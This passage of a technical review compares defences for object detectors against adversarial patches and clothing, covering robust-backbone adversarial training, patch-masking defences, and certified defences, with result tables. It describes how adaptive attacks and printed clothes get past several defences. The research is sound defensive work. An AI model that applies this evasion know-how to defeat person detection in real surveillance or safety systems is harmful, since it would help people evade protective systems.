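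Bayer and colleagues (2026) trained YOLOv10 against patches over several rounds. In each round, they computed patches against the current detector, then trained the detector on COCO with these patches on about a quarter of the people. This is a cruder form of adversarial training because the patches did not change within a round. Every retrained detector resisted the first patches better than the original did, but later patches were on average more harmful than the first ones.

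When Bayer and colleagues replaced the old patches with three new ones each round, the detector lost some of its resistance to the previous set. Keeping all the old patches prevented this. They still conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough.

### Starting from a robust backbone

None of these studies reports using a robust backbone. Li, Chen and Hu argue that this is a mistake. Usually, the backbone starts with ordinary ImageNet weights, and adversarial training begins only when the detector is trained for detection. They instead start from a backbone that was already adversarially trained on ImageNet, then adversarially train the whole detector. They use a low learning rate for the backbone so that it keeps what it learned in the first stage. All their attacks were l∞ perturbations, with a limit of 8 out of 255 on PASCAL VOC and 4 out of 255 on COCO.

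Their robust ResNet-50 comes from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, for which Hadi Salman and colleagues trained and released networks at several levels of robustness. Robust training lowers accuracy on clean ImageNet images too. Salman and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 75.80 per cent of them correctly, and the one trained against changes of up to 4 out of 255 classifies 63.86 per cent.

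To save time, Li, Chen and Hu use a method called FreeAT. The detector trains on the same batch of images four times in a row. Each time, one calculation gives the gradients used to update both the weights and the pixels. Each repeat starts from the perturbation the last one produced. They reduce the number of passes through the dataset to match, so training takes about as long as ordinary training. FreeAT worked about as well as full adversarial training with ten attack steps per update, which takes roughly ten times as long.

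On PASCAL VOC, a Faster R-CNN without adversarial training had an AP50 of 80.4 on clean images and 0.1 under an attack on its class labels. Adversarial training with an ordinary backbone gave 58.5 on clean images and 19.0 under attack. The new recipe raised these to 69.7 and 32.2, though clean AP50 was still about 11 points lower than without adversarial training. SSD improved less, from 54.8 to 58.2 on clean images and from 20.7 to 25.2 under attack.

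Li, Chen and Hu also retested an earlier defence, AARD, whose developers had reported an AP50 of 41.5 under attack. The original test used attack steps as large as the total change allowed. With steps a quarter of that size, the attack reduced AP50 to 0.7, slightly lower than an undefended detector's score under attack.

### How much of the gain comes from the backbone?

The new recipe changes more than the backbone. It also replaces the optimizer SGD with AdamW and cuts the backbone's learning rate to a tenth. The ordinary backbone behind the scores of 58.5 and 19.0 had also gone through normal detection training on VOC before adversarial training began. Li, Chen and Hu tested many of the combinations:

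| Starting weights | Optimizer | Backbone learning rate | Clean AP50 | AP50 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | SGD | full | 44.6 | 15.7 |
| Ordinary ImageNet | AdamW | full | 48.4 | 18.3 |
| Ordinary ImageNet, then VOC | SGD | full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Ordinary ImageNet, then VOC | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Robust ImageNet | SGD | full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Robust ImageNet | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
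| Robust ImageNet | SGD | one tenth | 67.9 | 31.1 |
| Robust ImageNet | AdamW | one tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| Robust ImageNet | SGD | zero (frozen) | 61.9 | 28.8 |
| Robust ImageNet | AdamW | zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |

The first and fifth rows differ only in ImageNet training, so they give the best comparison. The robust backbone raised AP50 under attack from 15.7 to 29.0 and clean AP50 from 44.6 to 64.7.

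The headline gain of 13.2 points under attack is harder to attribute to individual changes. With SGD at the full learning rate, switching to the robust backbone adds 10 points, and the other changes add about 3. But with AdamW at the full rate, the robust backbone adds only 1.2 points, and lowering the learning rate then adds 11. Presumably AdamW at the full rate changes the backbone so much that little of its robustness survives, so the benefit of robust starting weights depends on fine-tuning that preserves them.

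The results with frozen backbones support this explanation. The backbones' weights never changed during detection training, yet these detectors came within 3.4 points of the best result under attack, so most of the robustness must have come from ImageNet pre-training. Li, Chen and Hu did not test an ordinary backbone at the low learning rate, so it is unclear whether that would have helped. They did train detectors with ordinary backbones for ten times as long, but the robustness of these detectors levelled off far below that of detectors trained with the new recipe.

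The robust backbone helped on COCO as well, in three quite different detectors: Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR, a faster-learning relative of DETR. Each cell gives the AP50 on clean images, then under attack:

| Detector | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, ordinary backbone | Adversarial training, robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 → 0.1 | 41.2 → 18.6 | 49.3 → 25.5 |
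| FCOS | 60.9 → 1.4 | 35.6 → 17.7 | 46.6 → 25.2 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 → 0.2 | 44.8 → 18.4 | 49.1 → 27.7 |

A more robust backbone also produced more robust detectors. Li, Chen and Hu compared detectors built on two public versions of the ConvNeXt-T backbone, which other teams had adversarially trained on ImageNet in different ways. One version kept 44.4 per cent accuracy on attacked ImageNet images and the other 48.8 per cent. Detectors built on the second version scored 2 to 3 points higher under attack in all three designs. This is direct evidence that starting weights affect a detector's robustness. Both versions were trained on ImageNet, however, so the comparison did not test the effect of different pre-training images.

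Li, Chen and Hu conclude that the backbone matters more for robustness than the detection head. With the same robust ResNet-50, the three detector designs differed by only 2.5 points under attack, while changing the backbone to ConvNeXt-T added 4 to 7 points. Attacks also transferred better between detectors with the same type of backbone than between detectors with the same head. The backbone probably matters more because small errors in the early layers grow as they pass through the network. In an ImageNet classifier, adversarially training only the first half of the layers gave 38.56 per cent accuracy under attack, while training only the second half gave 9.88 per cent.

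### Combining patches with small changes to the whole image

*PBCAT*, by Li, Zhu and colleagues, applies the same approach to patches. Training starts from Salman and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 and continues on COCO, with two kinds of perturbation in each image.

The first is a patch. Every labelled object has a 50 per cent chance of getting one, at a random position near the middle of its box. A fixed position would be a problem because the detector could learn to work out the box from the patch. The method divides the square into 64 sub-patches, measures how strongly the loss reacts to the pixels in each, and keeps the 32 with the largest average gradients. The second perturbation is a faint l∞ change to the whole image:

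$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \delta_p \odot M + \delta_g, \qquad \|\delta_g\|_\infty \le 4/255$$

The side of the square is about 0.28 times the diagonal of the object's box. For a person whose box is 90 by 120 pixels, the diagonal is 150 pixels and the square is 42 pixels wide. The method keeps half of the square, about 900 pixels, which is the area of a 30 by 30 patch. The patch of Thys and colleagues would also be this size on this person, based on the scale given in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*. However, the training patches can change each pixel by at most 64 out of 255, while a real patch has no such limit, so the changes in the tests are stronger than those in training.

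Choosing sub-patches by gradient takes little extra computation because the attack already computes the gradients. Earlier methods for classifiers try several positions or candidate patches, and that computation would multiply with the number of objects in the image. Training Faster R-CNN on eight graphics cards took 44 hours with PBCAT and 34 hours with Li, Chen and Hu's recipe. Neither figure includes the backbone's adversarial pre-training, which takes three to four times as long as ordinary pre-training. Developers who can download a robust backbone can skip that step, but Li, Zhu and colleagues left out YOLO detectors because no robust backbones were available for them.

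They tested the detectors with adaptive attacks, which the attacker computes against the defended model. The table gives AP50 for people. The patch tests used INRIA, and the clothing tests used a computer-generated person in front of 130 photographed backgrounds. MTD and AdvOD were trained with two different forms of l∞ adversarial training, and AdvOD is the detector that Li, Chen and Hu released.

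| Training of Faster R-CNN | Backbone | Clean INRIA | Patch (Thys and colleagues) | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| MTD | ordinary | 92.3 | 54.6 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| AdvOD | robust | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | robust | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT doubled the detector's score under the patch attack. It also made the detector work reasonably well against clothing that had hidden almost everyone wearing it, though its training included no clothing patterns. Li, Zhu and colleagues also tested the detector on four videos of people in real adversarial clothes. They report that it detected the people in most frames, but give no figures.

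The PBCAT paper describes the loss of clean accuracy as slight, which is true on INRIA, but the people in that dataset are easy to detect. The paper gives no clean score for PBCAT on COCO, where similar training by Li, Chen and Hu lowered Faster R-CNN's clean accuracy by about 13 points.

Training on patches alone did not work:

| Perturbations during training | Patch (Thys and colleagues) | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
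|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patch and whole-image change | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Random half of the sub-patches and whole-image change | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Half with the largest gradients and whole-image change | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

When adversarial training used only square patches, the detector did slightly worse against the patch attack than one with no defence. If this version also started from the robust backbone, as the others did, combining robust starting weights with patch training was not enough. The training patches may have been too weak. Metzen and colleagues found something similar in classifiers, where standard adversarial training left only 6 per cent accuracy against patches optimized over many images.

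PBCAT's results are very sensitive to its settings. When it kept 70 per cent of the sub-patches instead of 50, the AdvTexture score fell from 60.2 to 19.0. Treating every pixel as its own sub-patch reduced the AdvTexture score to 20.4 but slightly raised the AdvCaT score. In a version with 16 sub-patches, doubling the width of the training patch lowered all three scores. Li, Zhu and colleagues compared these settings on the same three attacks used for the main results, so some of PBCAT's advantage may come from settings that happen to suit those attacks.

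The PBCAT paper's text and tables also disagree in several places. According to the text, the best defence without adversarial training is SAC, which finds and removes patches and scores 57.1 against the patch, but the table gives 64.4 for Jedi, a similar method. The paper reports that l∞ training outperformed all such defences, but AdvOD, which uses l∞ training, scored 56.1, lower than both. PBCAT's AdvTexture score is 60.2 in the main results and 63.3 in the tests of its components, and its lead over AdvOD against small patches on COCO is 6.1 points in the text and 7.1 in the table. PBCAT still comes first in every case, but the claim about l∞ training is true only for AdvOD against adversarial clothing. The paper also describes Metzen and colleagues' earlier traffic-light training as a classification method and does not test it, so the results don't show how PBCAT compares with it.

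### Does the robust backbone help against patches?

The appendix to *PBCAT* allows a rough comparison of adversarial training with and without a robust backbone. Li, Zhu and colleagues trained MTD themselves, without a robust backbone, whereas AdvOD has one. Both detectors were trained only on l∞ perturbations of COCO images.

Against the patch, AdvOD scored only 1.5 points higher than MTD and kept a slightly smaller share of its clean AP50, 58 per cent compared with MTD's 59 per cent. AdvOD's lead was 5 points against AdvCaT and much larger against AdvTexture, where it scored 30.5 and MTD scored 1.4.

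The two detectors also differ in how they create their training attacks. MTD computes one attack that most increases the label errors and another that most increases the box errors, then trains on the more damaging of the two, while AdvOD attacks labels and boxes at once. This difference probably matters little, because Li, Chen and Hu got similar results from the two methods on VOC with the same backbone. Differences in the optimizer or learning rate could matter more, as the VOC experiments showed. The comparison used one detector of each kind and no repeated runs, so the AdvTexture result is only a promising sign that robust pre-training can help against large patterns, and the patch result gives no sign that it helps against small ones.

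Li, Zhu and colleagues write that successful adversarial training of detectors requires a robust backbone. Li, Chen and Hu's results show that a robust backbone helps greatly against l∞ attacks, but *PBCAT* does not test its patch training with an ordinary backbone, which would show directly whether its results require a robust one.

### When l∞ training makes a detector look worse

The results for the other two detectors are less encouraging for l∞ training. The "small patches" here cover 1 to 5 per cent of each object's box, and the attacker computed them separately for each COCO image.

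| Detector | Training | Small patches on COCO | Patch (Thys and colleagues) | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Ordinary | 17.6 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | AdvOD | 26.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 27.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 7.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | AdvOD | 32.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 32.7 | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

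FCOS with a robust backbone and l∞ training scored 29.9 against the patch of Thys and colleagues, far below the undefended detector's 53.9. Even PBCAT improved on the undefended detector by only 4 points. In DN-DETR, l∞ training helped against patches but did not protect against either kind of clothing.

The FCOS result may be due to poor patch optimization on the undefended detector, which made it seem more robust than it was. Wu and colleagues found that printed posters fooled FCOS more easily than the other detectors, even though they had computed the patterns for other models. Adversarially trained networks also tend to have more regular gradients, which could make it easier for an attacker to find a strong patch. If so, the defended FCOS was attacked with better-optimized patches than the undefended one. Trying patches from other detectors on the undefended FCOS would help to settle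 this, but Li, Zhu and colleagues ran such transfer tests only between detectors trained with PBCAT. In those tests, each detector was most vulnerable to the patches computed for it, which suggests that the attacks on PBCAT-trained detectors were not failing.

A stronger attack can still defeat l∞ training with a robust backbone. In one test in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, from the same research group, the attacker could choose the colour of every point on a shirt and trousers, without having to repeat a pattern or imitate camouflage. Li, Chen and Hu's adversarially trained Faster R-CNN had an AP50 of 93.72 when the computer-generated person wore a random texture and 5.97 when the texture was optimized against the detector. What appears to be the same detector scored 30.5 and 39.6 against the more restricted clothing attacks in *PBCAT*.

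The team then printed one set of clothes designed to defeat several defences at once. They filmed two people turning in a circle while wearing the clothes. Each of nine defended detectors, including the adversarially trained one, missed the wearer in more than 64 per cent of the images. The nine did not include PBCAT.

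## How well do defences that find, mask or certify against patches work?

Developers can also protect a detector by finding and removing the patch in the image before the detector runs. The best of these defences restore much of the lost accuracy when the attacker doesn't know about them, but many fail against an attacker who does. Certified defences come with a proof that no single patch of a given size can hide certain objects. When the patch is on the object itself, the proof has so far covered, at best, little more than a quarter of objects.

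### How a defence finds a patch

Local gradients smoothing (LGS) looks for sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. *Adversarial Pixel Masking* (Chiang, Chan and Wu, 2021) tested a version that divides the image into blocks of 40 by 40 pixels and adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels in each block. If the total exceeds a threshold, LGS treats the block as part of a patch and smooths it. This total resembles the total variation that many attackers already keep low, so an attacker who smooths the patch a little more may stay below the threshold.

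Jedi measures entropy, which is high when an area contains many different pixel values in similar amounts:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of pixels with the value $v$. An area of a single grey has an entropy of 0 bits, and an area where all 256 grey levels are equally common has an entropy of 8 bits. Entropy ignores the order of the pixels: the rows 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1 both have an entropy of 1 bit, although the differences between neighbours add up to 3 in the first row and 1 in the second. Smoothing a patch should therefore help an attacker less against Jedi than against LGS. Once Jedi has found the high-entropy spots, an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it) extends them to the whole patch. Jedi then fills this area from the edge inwards with weighted averages of the surrounding pixels.

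SAC, short for "segment and complete", trains a segmentation network on example patches to label every pixel as patch or background. The network may find only part of a patch, so a second step completes the shape before SAC removes the patch.

NAPGuard is itself a detector that looks for patches instead of people or cars. Its training set, GAP, has 9,266 images with 25 kinds of patch. NAPGuard marks patches with rectangles, so it works less well on round or dog-shaped ones.

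NutNet is trained only on clean images. It splits an image into blocks and rebuilds each one with an autoencoder, which is deliberately trained to be bad at rebuilding anything that doesn't look like those images. If a rebuilt block is very different from the original, NutNet treats it as part of a patch and paints it grey.

*DisPatch* also relies on a generative model, but it repaints the suspicious areas with plausible content. A diffusion model redraws every other square of a checkerboard laid over the image, using the remaining squares as context, and then swaps the two sets. The two passes give a complete new image. The method then splits the pixels into those that changed little and those that changed a lot, and replaces only the second group. Because there are always two groups, it also repaints part of every clean image. *DisPatch* reports an overall AP50 of 89.3 under hiding attacks.

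### Results on one benchmark

Zheng and colleagues compared nine defences of this type on their eleven detectors, using the same patches for each. Besides LGS, Jedi, SAC, NAPGuard and NutNet, they tested four others. PAD uses SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, to find regions that don't fit their surroundings. Adyolo adds a "patch" class to YOLO, Zmask looks for unusually strong activity inside a network, and DIFFender uses a diffusion model guided by text. The table shows AP50 for people:

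| Defence | Average under attack | Worst case under attack | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 |
| Adyolo | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 |
| Zmask | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 |

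The defended averages can't be compared directly with the undefended score of 30.74, because they probably cover different attacks. Zheng and colleagues also give scores with and without a defence for five attacks and six of the defences. Undefended detectors score higher on these five attacks, averaging 51.9, mainly because the natural-looking patches were weak even without a defence. The defended averages are almost the same as in the table, at 76.5 for both NutNet and PAD and 61.0 for SAC. On this fairer comparison, NutNet and PAD gained about 25 points instead of 45, and SAC gained 9 instead of 30.

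Deformable DETR was the worst case for eight of the nine defences and was also the most vulnerable detector without a defence. YOLOv7, the newest detector, benefited least. NutNet lowered its average score under attack from 65.14 to 63.66 and its clean AP50 from 95.58 to 87.20. A detector that already resists patches fairly well can lose more from mistaken masking than it gains from the defence.

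Some of the defences are too slow for live video. At 25 frames per second, a defence has 40 milliseconds to process each frame. SAC took 44 milliseconds per image, NutNet took 71, and PAD took about 30 seconds.

PAD also did much worse in front of a camera than in the digital tests. It found the printed patches, but it often mistook people for patches and masked them too. LGS and NAPGuard still worked well.

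Most defences are designed for hiding attacks, but Zheng and colleagues also tested them on patches meant to look like a "person" to YOLOv2. PAD and NutNet reduced the attack's AP50 from 35.43 to zero, and NAPGuard reduced it to 1.04. Adyolo left it at 35.13, probably because it classified the patch as a person rather than a patch. According to the paper, Adyolo was the only defence that made the results worse, but Zmask and DIFFender also raised the attack's score on SSD from 2.99 to about 12.

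### Why finding the patch exactly is not the same as protecting the detector

Zheng and colleagues show that judging a defence by how accurately it locates patches, as some papers do, can be misleading. NAPGuard located patches far more accurately than any other defence, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating patches.

Location accuracy here is the IoU between the defence's mask and the true patch, which penalizes covering too much as well as too little. A mask with a lower IoU can therefore protect the detector better. If a mask covers all of a 2,500-pixel patch and 7,500 pixels of background, its IoU is 0.25, but it removes the whole patch. A mask that covers half of the patch and no background has an IoU of 0.5, yet the half it leaves visible may be enough to fool the detector. Against AdvTexture patches, PAD had an IoU of 0.21, compared with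 0.32 for SAC, but PAD raised AP50 by 28 points while SAC raised it by 14.

Locating the patch still matters, and NAPGuard's own results depend heavily on it. Its IoU was 0.77 against the patches of Huang and colleagues, where it raised AP50 by 43 points, and 0.35 against the diffusion patches, where it raised AP50 by only 3. The second gain was smaller partly because the diffusion patches did less damage, so there was less to restore.

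The defences located large patches more accurately than small ones but protected the detection of people less well against them, because a large patch hides more of the person even after the defence has painted it over.

### What the defence learned from

Natural-looking patches got past many of the defences. To allow for their weaker effect, the next table gives the share of the lost AP50 that each defence restored, calculated from Zheng and colleagues' scores and the average clean score of 92.70:

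| Defence | Huang and colleagues | Thys and colleagues | AdvTexture | GAN patches | Diffusion patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 22% | 31% | 30% | 0% | 1% |
| Adyolo | 35% | 40% | 41% | 10% | 4% |
| NAPGuard | 76% | 69% | 49% | 40% | 13% |
| PAD | 66% | 59% | 59% | 50% | 62% |
| NutNet | 56% | 65% | 74% | 37% | 47% |

The first three defences learned from examples of patches, and their performance dropped sharply on the diffusion patches. PAD and NutNet, which did not learn from patches, were more consistent.

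Zheng and colleagues conclude that defences miss natural-looking patches because these differ from the patches the defences have seen. The usual explanation was that natural-looking patches contain less high-frequency detail and so blend into the picture, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in frequency between them and other patches. They then compared the patches using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features of an image classifier. For patches computed on Faster R-CNN, the distance between those of Huang and colleagues and those of Thys and colleagues was 57, while the natural-looking patches were about 150 away from both.

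One exception among the results fits this explanation well and shows that an unfamiliar patch can evade a defence without looking natural. AdvTexture patches computed on YOLOv2 are garish, but they are far from the other garish patches, at a distance of 163 from those of Huang and colleagues. NAPGuard protected YOLOv2 poorly against them, with an AP50 of 47.48, compared with 72.87 for the patches of Huang and colleagues.

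To test the idea directly, the team retrained SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on their own benchmark images, which contain many more kinds of patch. AP50 rose by 15.09 points on average over seven attacks. The gains varied widely:

| Defence | Three garish patch types | Two natural-looking types | Two types left out of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | +16.6 | +7.4 | +48.7 |
| Adyolo | +6.6 | +6.6 | +16.7 |
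| NAPGuard | +8.7 | +10.4 | +20.8 |

The largest gains were against the two patch types left out of retraining, Wu and colleagues' patches and a similar T-shirt attack. This is the best evidence that varied examples help a defence recognize new patches. But SAC's 67-point gain against Wu and colleagues' patches, from 4.17 to 71.29, alone adds over 3 points to the overall average. For the other five types, retraining and testing seem to have used the same patterns on different images, so those gains are weaker evidence that the defences can handle new patches.

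More training data did not always improve detection of patches. NAPGuard's score against Wu and colleagues' patches fell from 52.21 to 43.85 after retraining on APRICOT, Braunegg and colleagues' photographs of printed patches. APRICOT is small, and its patches are designed to make detectors report objects that aren't there, which may be why retraining on it did little to help NAPGuard find patches that hide people.

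After retraining, NAPGuard scored between 85 and 86 against all five familiar types, only about 7 points below the average clean score, even though it had painted over part of each person. Covering part of a person may therefore explain less of the benchmark's 62-point drop than Huang and colleagues' results with grey patches on INRIA suggest.

These findings concern the defence's training data; the detectors and their weights stayed the same. A developer could improve SAC this way without knowing how the detector was trained, but the results don't show whether different ImageNet or COCO training of the detector would have helped.

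A generative defence also depends on the clean images used to train it. *DisPatch* assumes that the defender can train the diffusion model on the same data as the detector. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded detector may have access only to its own images, and a diffusion model trained on those alone might treat unusual but harmless objects as patches.

### Defences built around a pre-trained detector

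Chiang and colleagues designed adversarial pixel masking (APM) for developers who start from public weights. It places a small network, MaskNet, in front of the detector. MaskNet gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1, and the pixel is multiplied by that value before it reaches the detector. The training objective is

$$\min_\xi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{p} L\left(f_\theta(x' \odot g_\xi(x')),\, y\right)\right]$$

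Here $x'$ is the image with patch $p$, $g_\xi$ is MaskNet and $f_\theta$ is the detector. This is adversarial training, except that only MaskNet's weights $\xi$ change, so clean accuracy should suffer less. For INRIA, the team first fine-tuned the detector on the new images and also let its weights change during APM training. The table shows mAP for YOLOv3:

| Defence | COCO, clean | COCO, noise patch | COCO, attack | INRIA, clean | INRIA, noise patch | INRIA, attack |
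|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 48.1 | 26.1 | 87.4 | 84.9 | 0.0 |
| LGS | 48.9 | 45.4 | 44.0 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 73.3 |
| Adversarial training of the detector | 51.6 | 49.4 | 41.9 | 88.9 | 95.4 | 48.6 |
| APM | 52.0 | 48.5 | 46.8 | 87.8 | 92.2 | 88.3 |

On COCO, APM removed nearly all of the damage beyond what a noise patch caused, and clean accuracy hardly changed. The attack on APM also took MaskNet into account, which made it a harder test than the one for LGS. But it ran for only 30 steps on COCO and 100 on INRIA, whereas the patch attacks on people described earlier optimize one pattern over thousands of images.

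On INRIA, adversarial training gave a higher score with noise patches than on clean images. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the detector had learned to use the patch as a sign of a person, because every person in its training images wore one. They write that APM avoids this, but its score also rose with noise patches, from 87.8 to 92.2. When they kept the detector's weights fixed, the score rose only from 83.0 to 84.7. When the weights could change, the detector may have learned that a masked square in the right place means a person. When the patches moved to the bottom of the box, APM's score under attack fell from 88.6 to 81.7.

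Yerushalmi Levi, Grolman and colleagues (2025), in *KDAT*, change the detector itself but fine-tune it on only 200 images. They make two copies of it. The teacher's weights stay fixed, and it sees the clean image. The student sees the same image with patches and learns to give the same output:

$$L = \alpha_1 L_{\text{OD}} + \alpha_2 L_{\text{FM}} + \alpha_3 L_{\text{CLS}} + \alpha_4 L_{\text{FA}}$$

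The first term is the ordinary detection loss. The other three compare the two copies' features, their class probabilities, and an output specific to the detector's design, such as objectness in Faster R-CNN or the decoder's output in DETR. For the feature comparison, the teacher's image has a black square in place of the patch, because the student's image doesn't show what is behind the patch. The weights $\alpha$ balance the terms.

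The team trained the student on DPatch attacks and also tested it on Brown and colleagues' type of patch, which it had not seen. These are the mAP scores in per cent at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on COCO, using only images in which the patch fooled the undefended detector:

| Defence | DETR, clean | DETR, attacked | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, attacked | Time per image with DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
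| None | 54.8 | 31.0 | 51.9 | 16.4 | 34 ms |
| LGS | 50.7 | 36.0 | 42.9 | 26.5 | 636 ms |
| SAC | 54.5 | 34.8 | 51.8 | 22.6 | 53 ms |
| PAD | 50.6 | 33.7 | 40.9 | 27.2 | 42,609 ms |
| KDAT | 57.9 | 43.5 | 50.1 | 31.6 | 34 ms |

KDAT gave the best scores under attack and, unlike the others, did not slow the detector down. The paper reports better clean accuracy for both detectors, but in this test Faster R-CNN's clean score fell by almost 2 points. PAD, among the best defences for people wearing patches, raised DETR's score by less than 3 points. Results for people evidently don't carry over to all COCO objects and patch positions.

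Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues also combined KDAT with defences that clean the image first, of which SAC worked best. On Faster R-CNN, KDAT and SAC together beat every defence used alone, with an average gain of 10 per cent on both clean and attacked images. SAC removes the patches it finds, and KDAT makes the detector less sensitive to those that remain.

### Attackers who know about the defence

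In most of these tests, the attacker computed the patch without considering the defence. In an adaptive attack, they include it in the objective:

$$\min_P \; \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{det}}(f(D(x'))) + \mu L_{\text{find}}(x')\right]$$

$D$ is the step that removes patches, and $L_{\text{find}}$ is high when the defence detects the patch. The patch must now both fool the object detector and avoid being found by the defence, and $\mu$ sets the balance between these two goals.

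Zheng and colleagues used the adaptive attacks from the original papers for five defences and designed new ones for others. They added the defence's output to the loss for NAPGuard and Adyolo, and made the patch smoother for LGS. Scores fell substantially for several defences, and SAC was especially easy to bypass. PAD's score changed little, and DIFFender was more resistant than NutNet. Jedi and Zmask were also fairly resistant, because a patch with low entropy or weak activity inside the network evades them but is less able to fool the detector.

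Chiang and colleagues report that a simple form of the attack on LGS, using smoother patches, lowered the defended detector's mAP on INRIA to 58.5, compared with 73.3 for ordinary patches. The smoother patches were slightly less effective against the undefended detector, so the lower mAP came from LGS working less well against them.

PAD's good result should be treated with caution. Its segmentation model gives the attacker no usable gradient, so Zheng and colleagues instead made the patch resemble its surroundings. This substitute attack failed, but other patches might still succeed. An attacker could use a differentiable model to imitate the segmentation model, or search without gradients as Lapid and colleagues did. DIFFender's randomness also makes optimization harder, but averaging over many random runs might overcome it. The retest of the earlier defence AARD showed that a defence's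 measured success can depend heavily on the attacker's settings.

KDAT offers very little protection against a determined attacker. Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues counted the optimization steps a patch needed to fool the detector. With KDAT, the average rose from 325 to 351 for Faster R-CNN (8 per cent) and from 384 to 426 for DETR (11 per cent). An attacker who can run the original number of steps can almost certainly run the extra ones. Adaptive attacks also bypass SAC easily, so combining it with KDAT probably doesn't stop an attacker who knows about both.

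Printed clothes can also defeat defences, as *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* showed. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) points out that developers had tested earlier defences only on patches, not on textures that cover a person. A defence that masks the whole texture would also mask most of the person.

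### What a certified defence guarantees

A certified defence relies on proof rather than on tests against known attacks. Each proof applies to one object in one image and covers every possible pattern, including those designed to defeat the defence, on patches of a stated size, shape and range of positions. Certified recall is the share of all objects for which the proof succeeds.

Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, gave the first such guarantee for hiding attacks. Their system runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that estimates where there are objects. Each feature in the second network depends on an area of only 33 by 33 pixels, so a small patch can reach only a few of them. Along one side of the feature grid, the number is at most

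$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

where $p$ is the width of the patch, $r$ the width of the area and $s$ the distance between neighbouring areas. With a patch 32 pixels wide and areas 8 pixels apart, this gives 8. The patch can therefore affect at most 64 of the 2,304 features in a 48 by 48 grid. For the proof, the system assumes the worst case, in which the patch removes all evidence of an object from those features, and checks whether enough remains elsewhere.

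If the second network finds an object where the detector has no box, DetectorGuard raises an alarm. For a certified object, it guarantees that the system will either detect part of the object or raise the alarm. It doesn't recover the missing box, so it is better suited to cars that can hand control to a driver. With Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, it raised false alarms on 2.9 per cent of clean images and lowered AP50 from 90.0 to 89.6. Running time roughly doubles on one graphics card but hardly changes on two.

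*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) recovers missing boxes by running the detector on masked copies of the image. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and blacks out each side of each line in turn, which gives 120 masked images. Wherever a single patch is, any line that doesn't cross it gives one masked image without the patch. The system keeps the boxes from the original image and adds boxes from the masked images that the original ones don't already cover, merging any added boxes that overlap.

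An attacker can still create false boxes in the images where the patch is visible, and these might cause the system to discard a good box. The proof therefore requires a box $B_m$ from a patch-free image to satisfy

$$\frac{\tau\,|B_m| - |B_m \setminus B_{\text{true}}|}{|B_{\text{true}}|} > T$$

Vertical bars mean area, and $B_m \setminus B_{\text{true}}$ is the part of the box outside the object. The system discards $B_m$ only if another box covers more than a share $\tau = 0.6$ of it. Suppose a person's true box has 20,000 pixels and a masked image yields a 10,000-pixel box around the upper half. The left side is then 0.6 × 10,000 / 20,000 = 0.3, so whatever the attacker does, the output will include a box that covers more than 30 per cent of the person.

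The main results use $T = 0$, so a box that covers any part of the object is enough. The box may also be far too large, which would count as a miss under AP50. The guarantee applies only to hiding attacks and doesn't limit false detections.

The table shows the percentage of objects certified against one square patch that covers 1 per cent of the image. "Far" means more than a tenth of the image away. The detectors are YOLOR, a one-stage design, and a Mask R-CNN with a Swin transformer backbone.

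| Defence, dataset and detector | Clean AP50, without and with defence | Patch far away | Patch nearby | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard, VOC, YOLOR | 94.3 → 93.0 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| ObjectSeeker, VOC, YOLOR | 94.3 → 92.9 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| ObjectSeeker, VOC, Swin | 93.9 → 92.6 | 68.0 | 55.2 | 22.5 |
| DetectorGuard, COCO, YOLOR | 70.3 → 69.6 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
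| ObjectSeeker, COCO, YOLOR | 70.3 → 69.3 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
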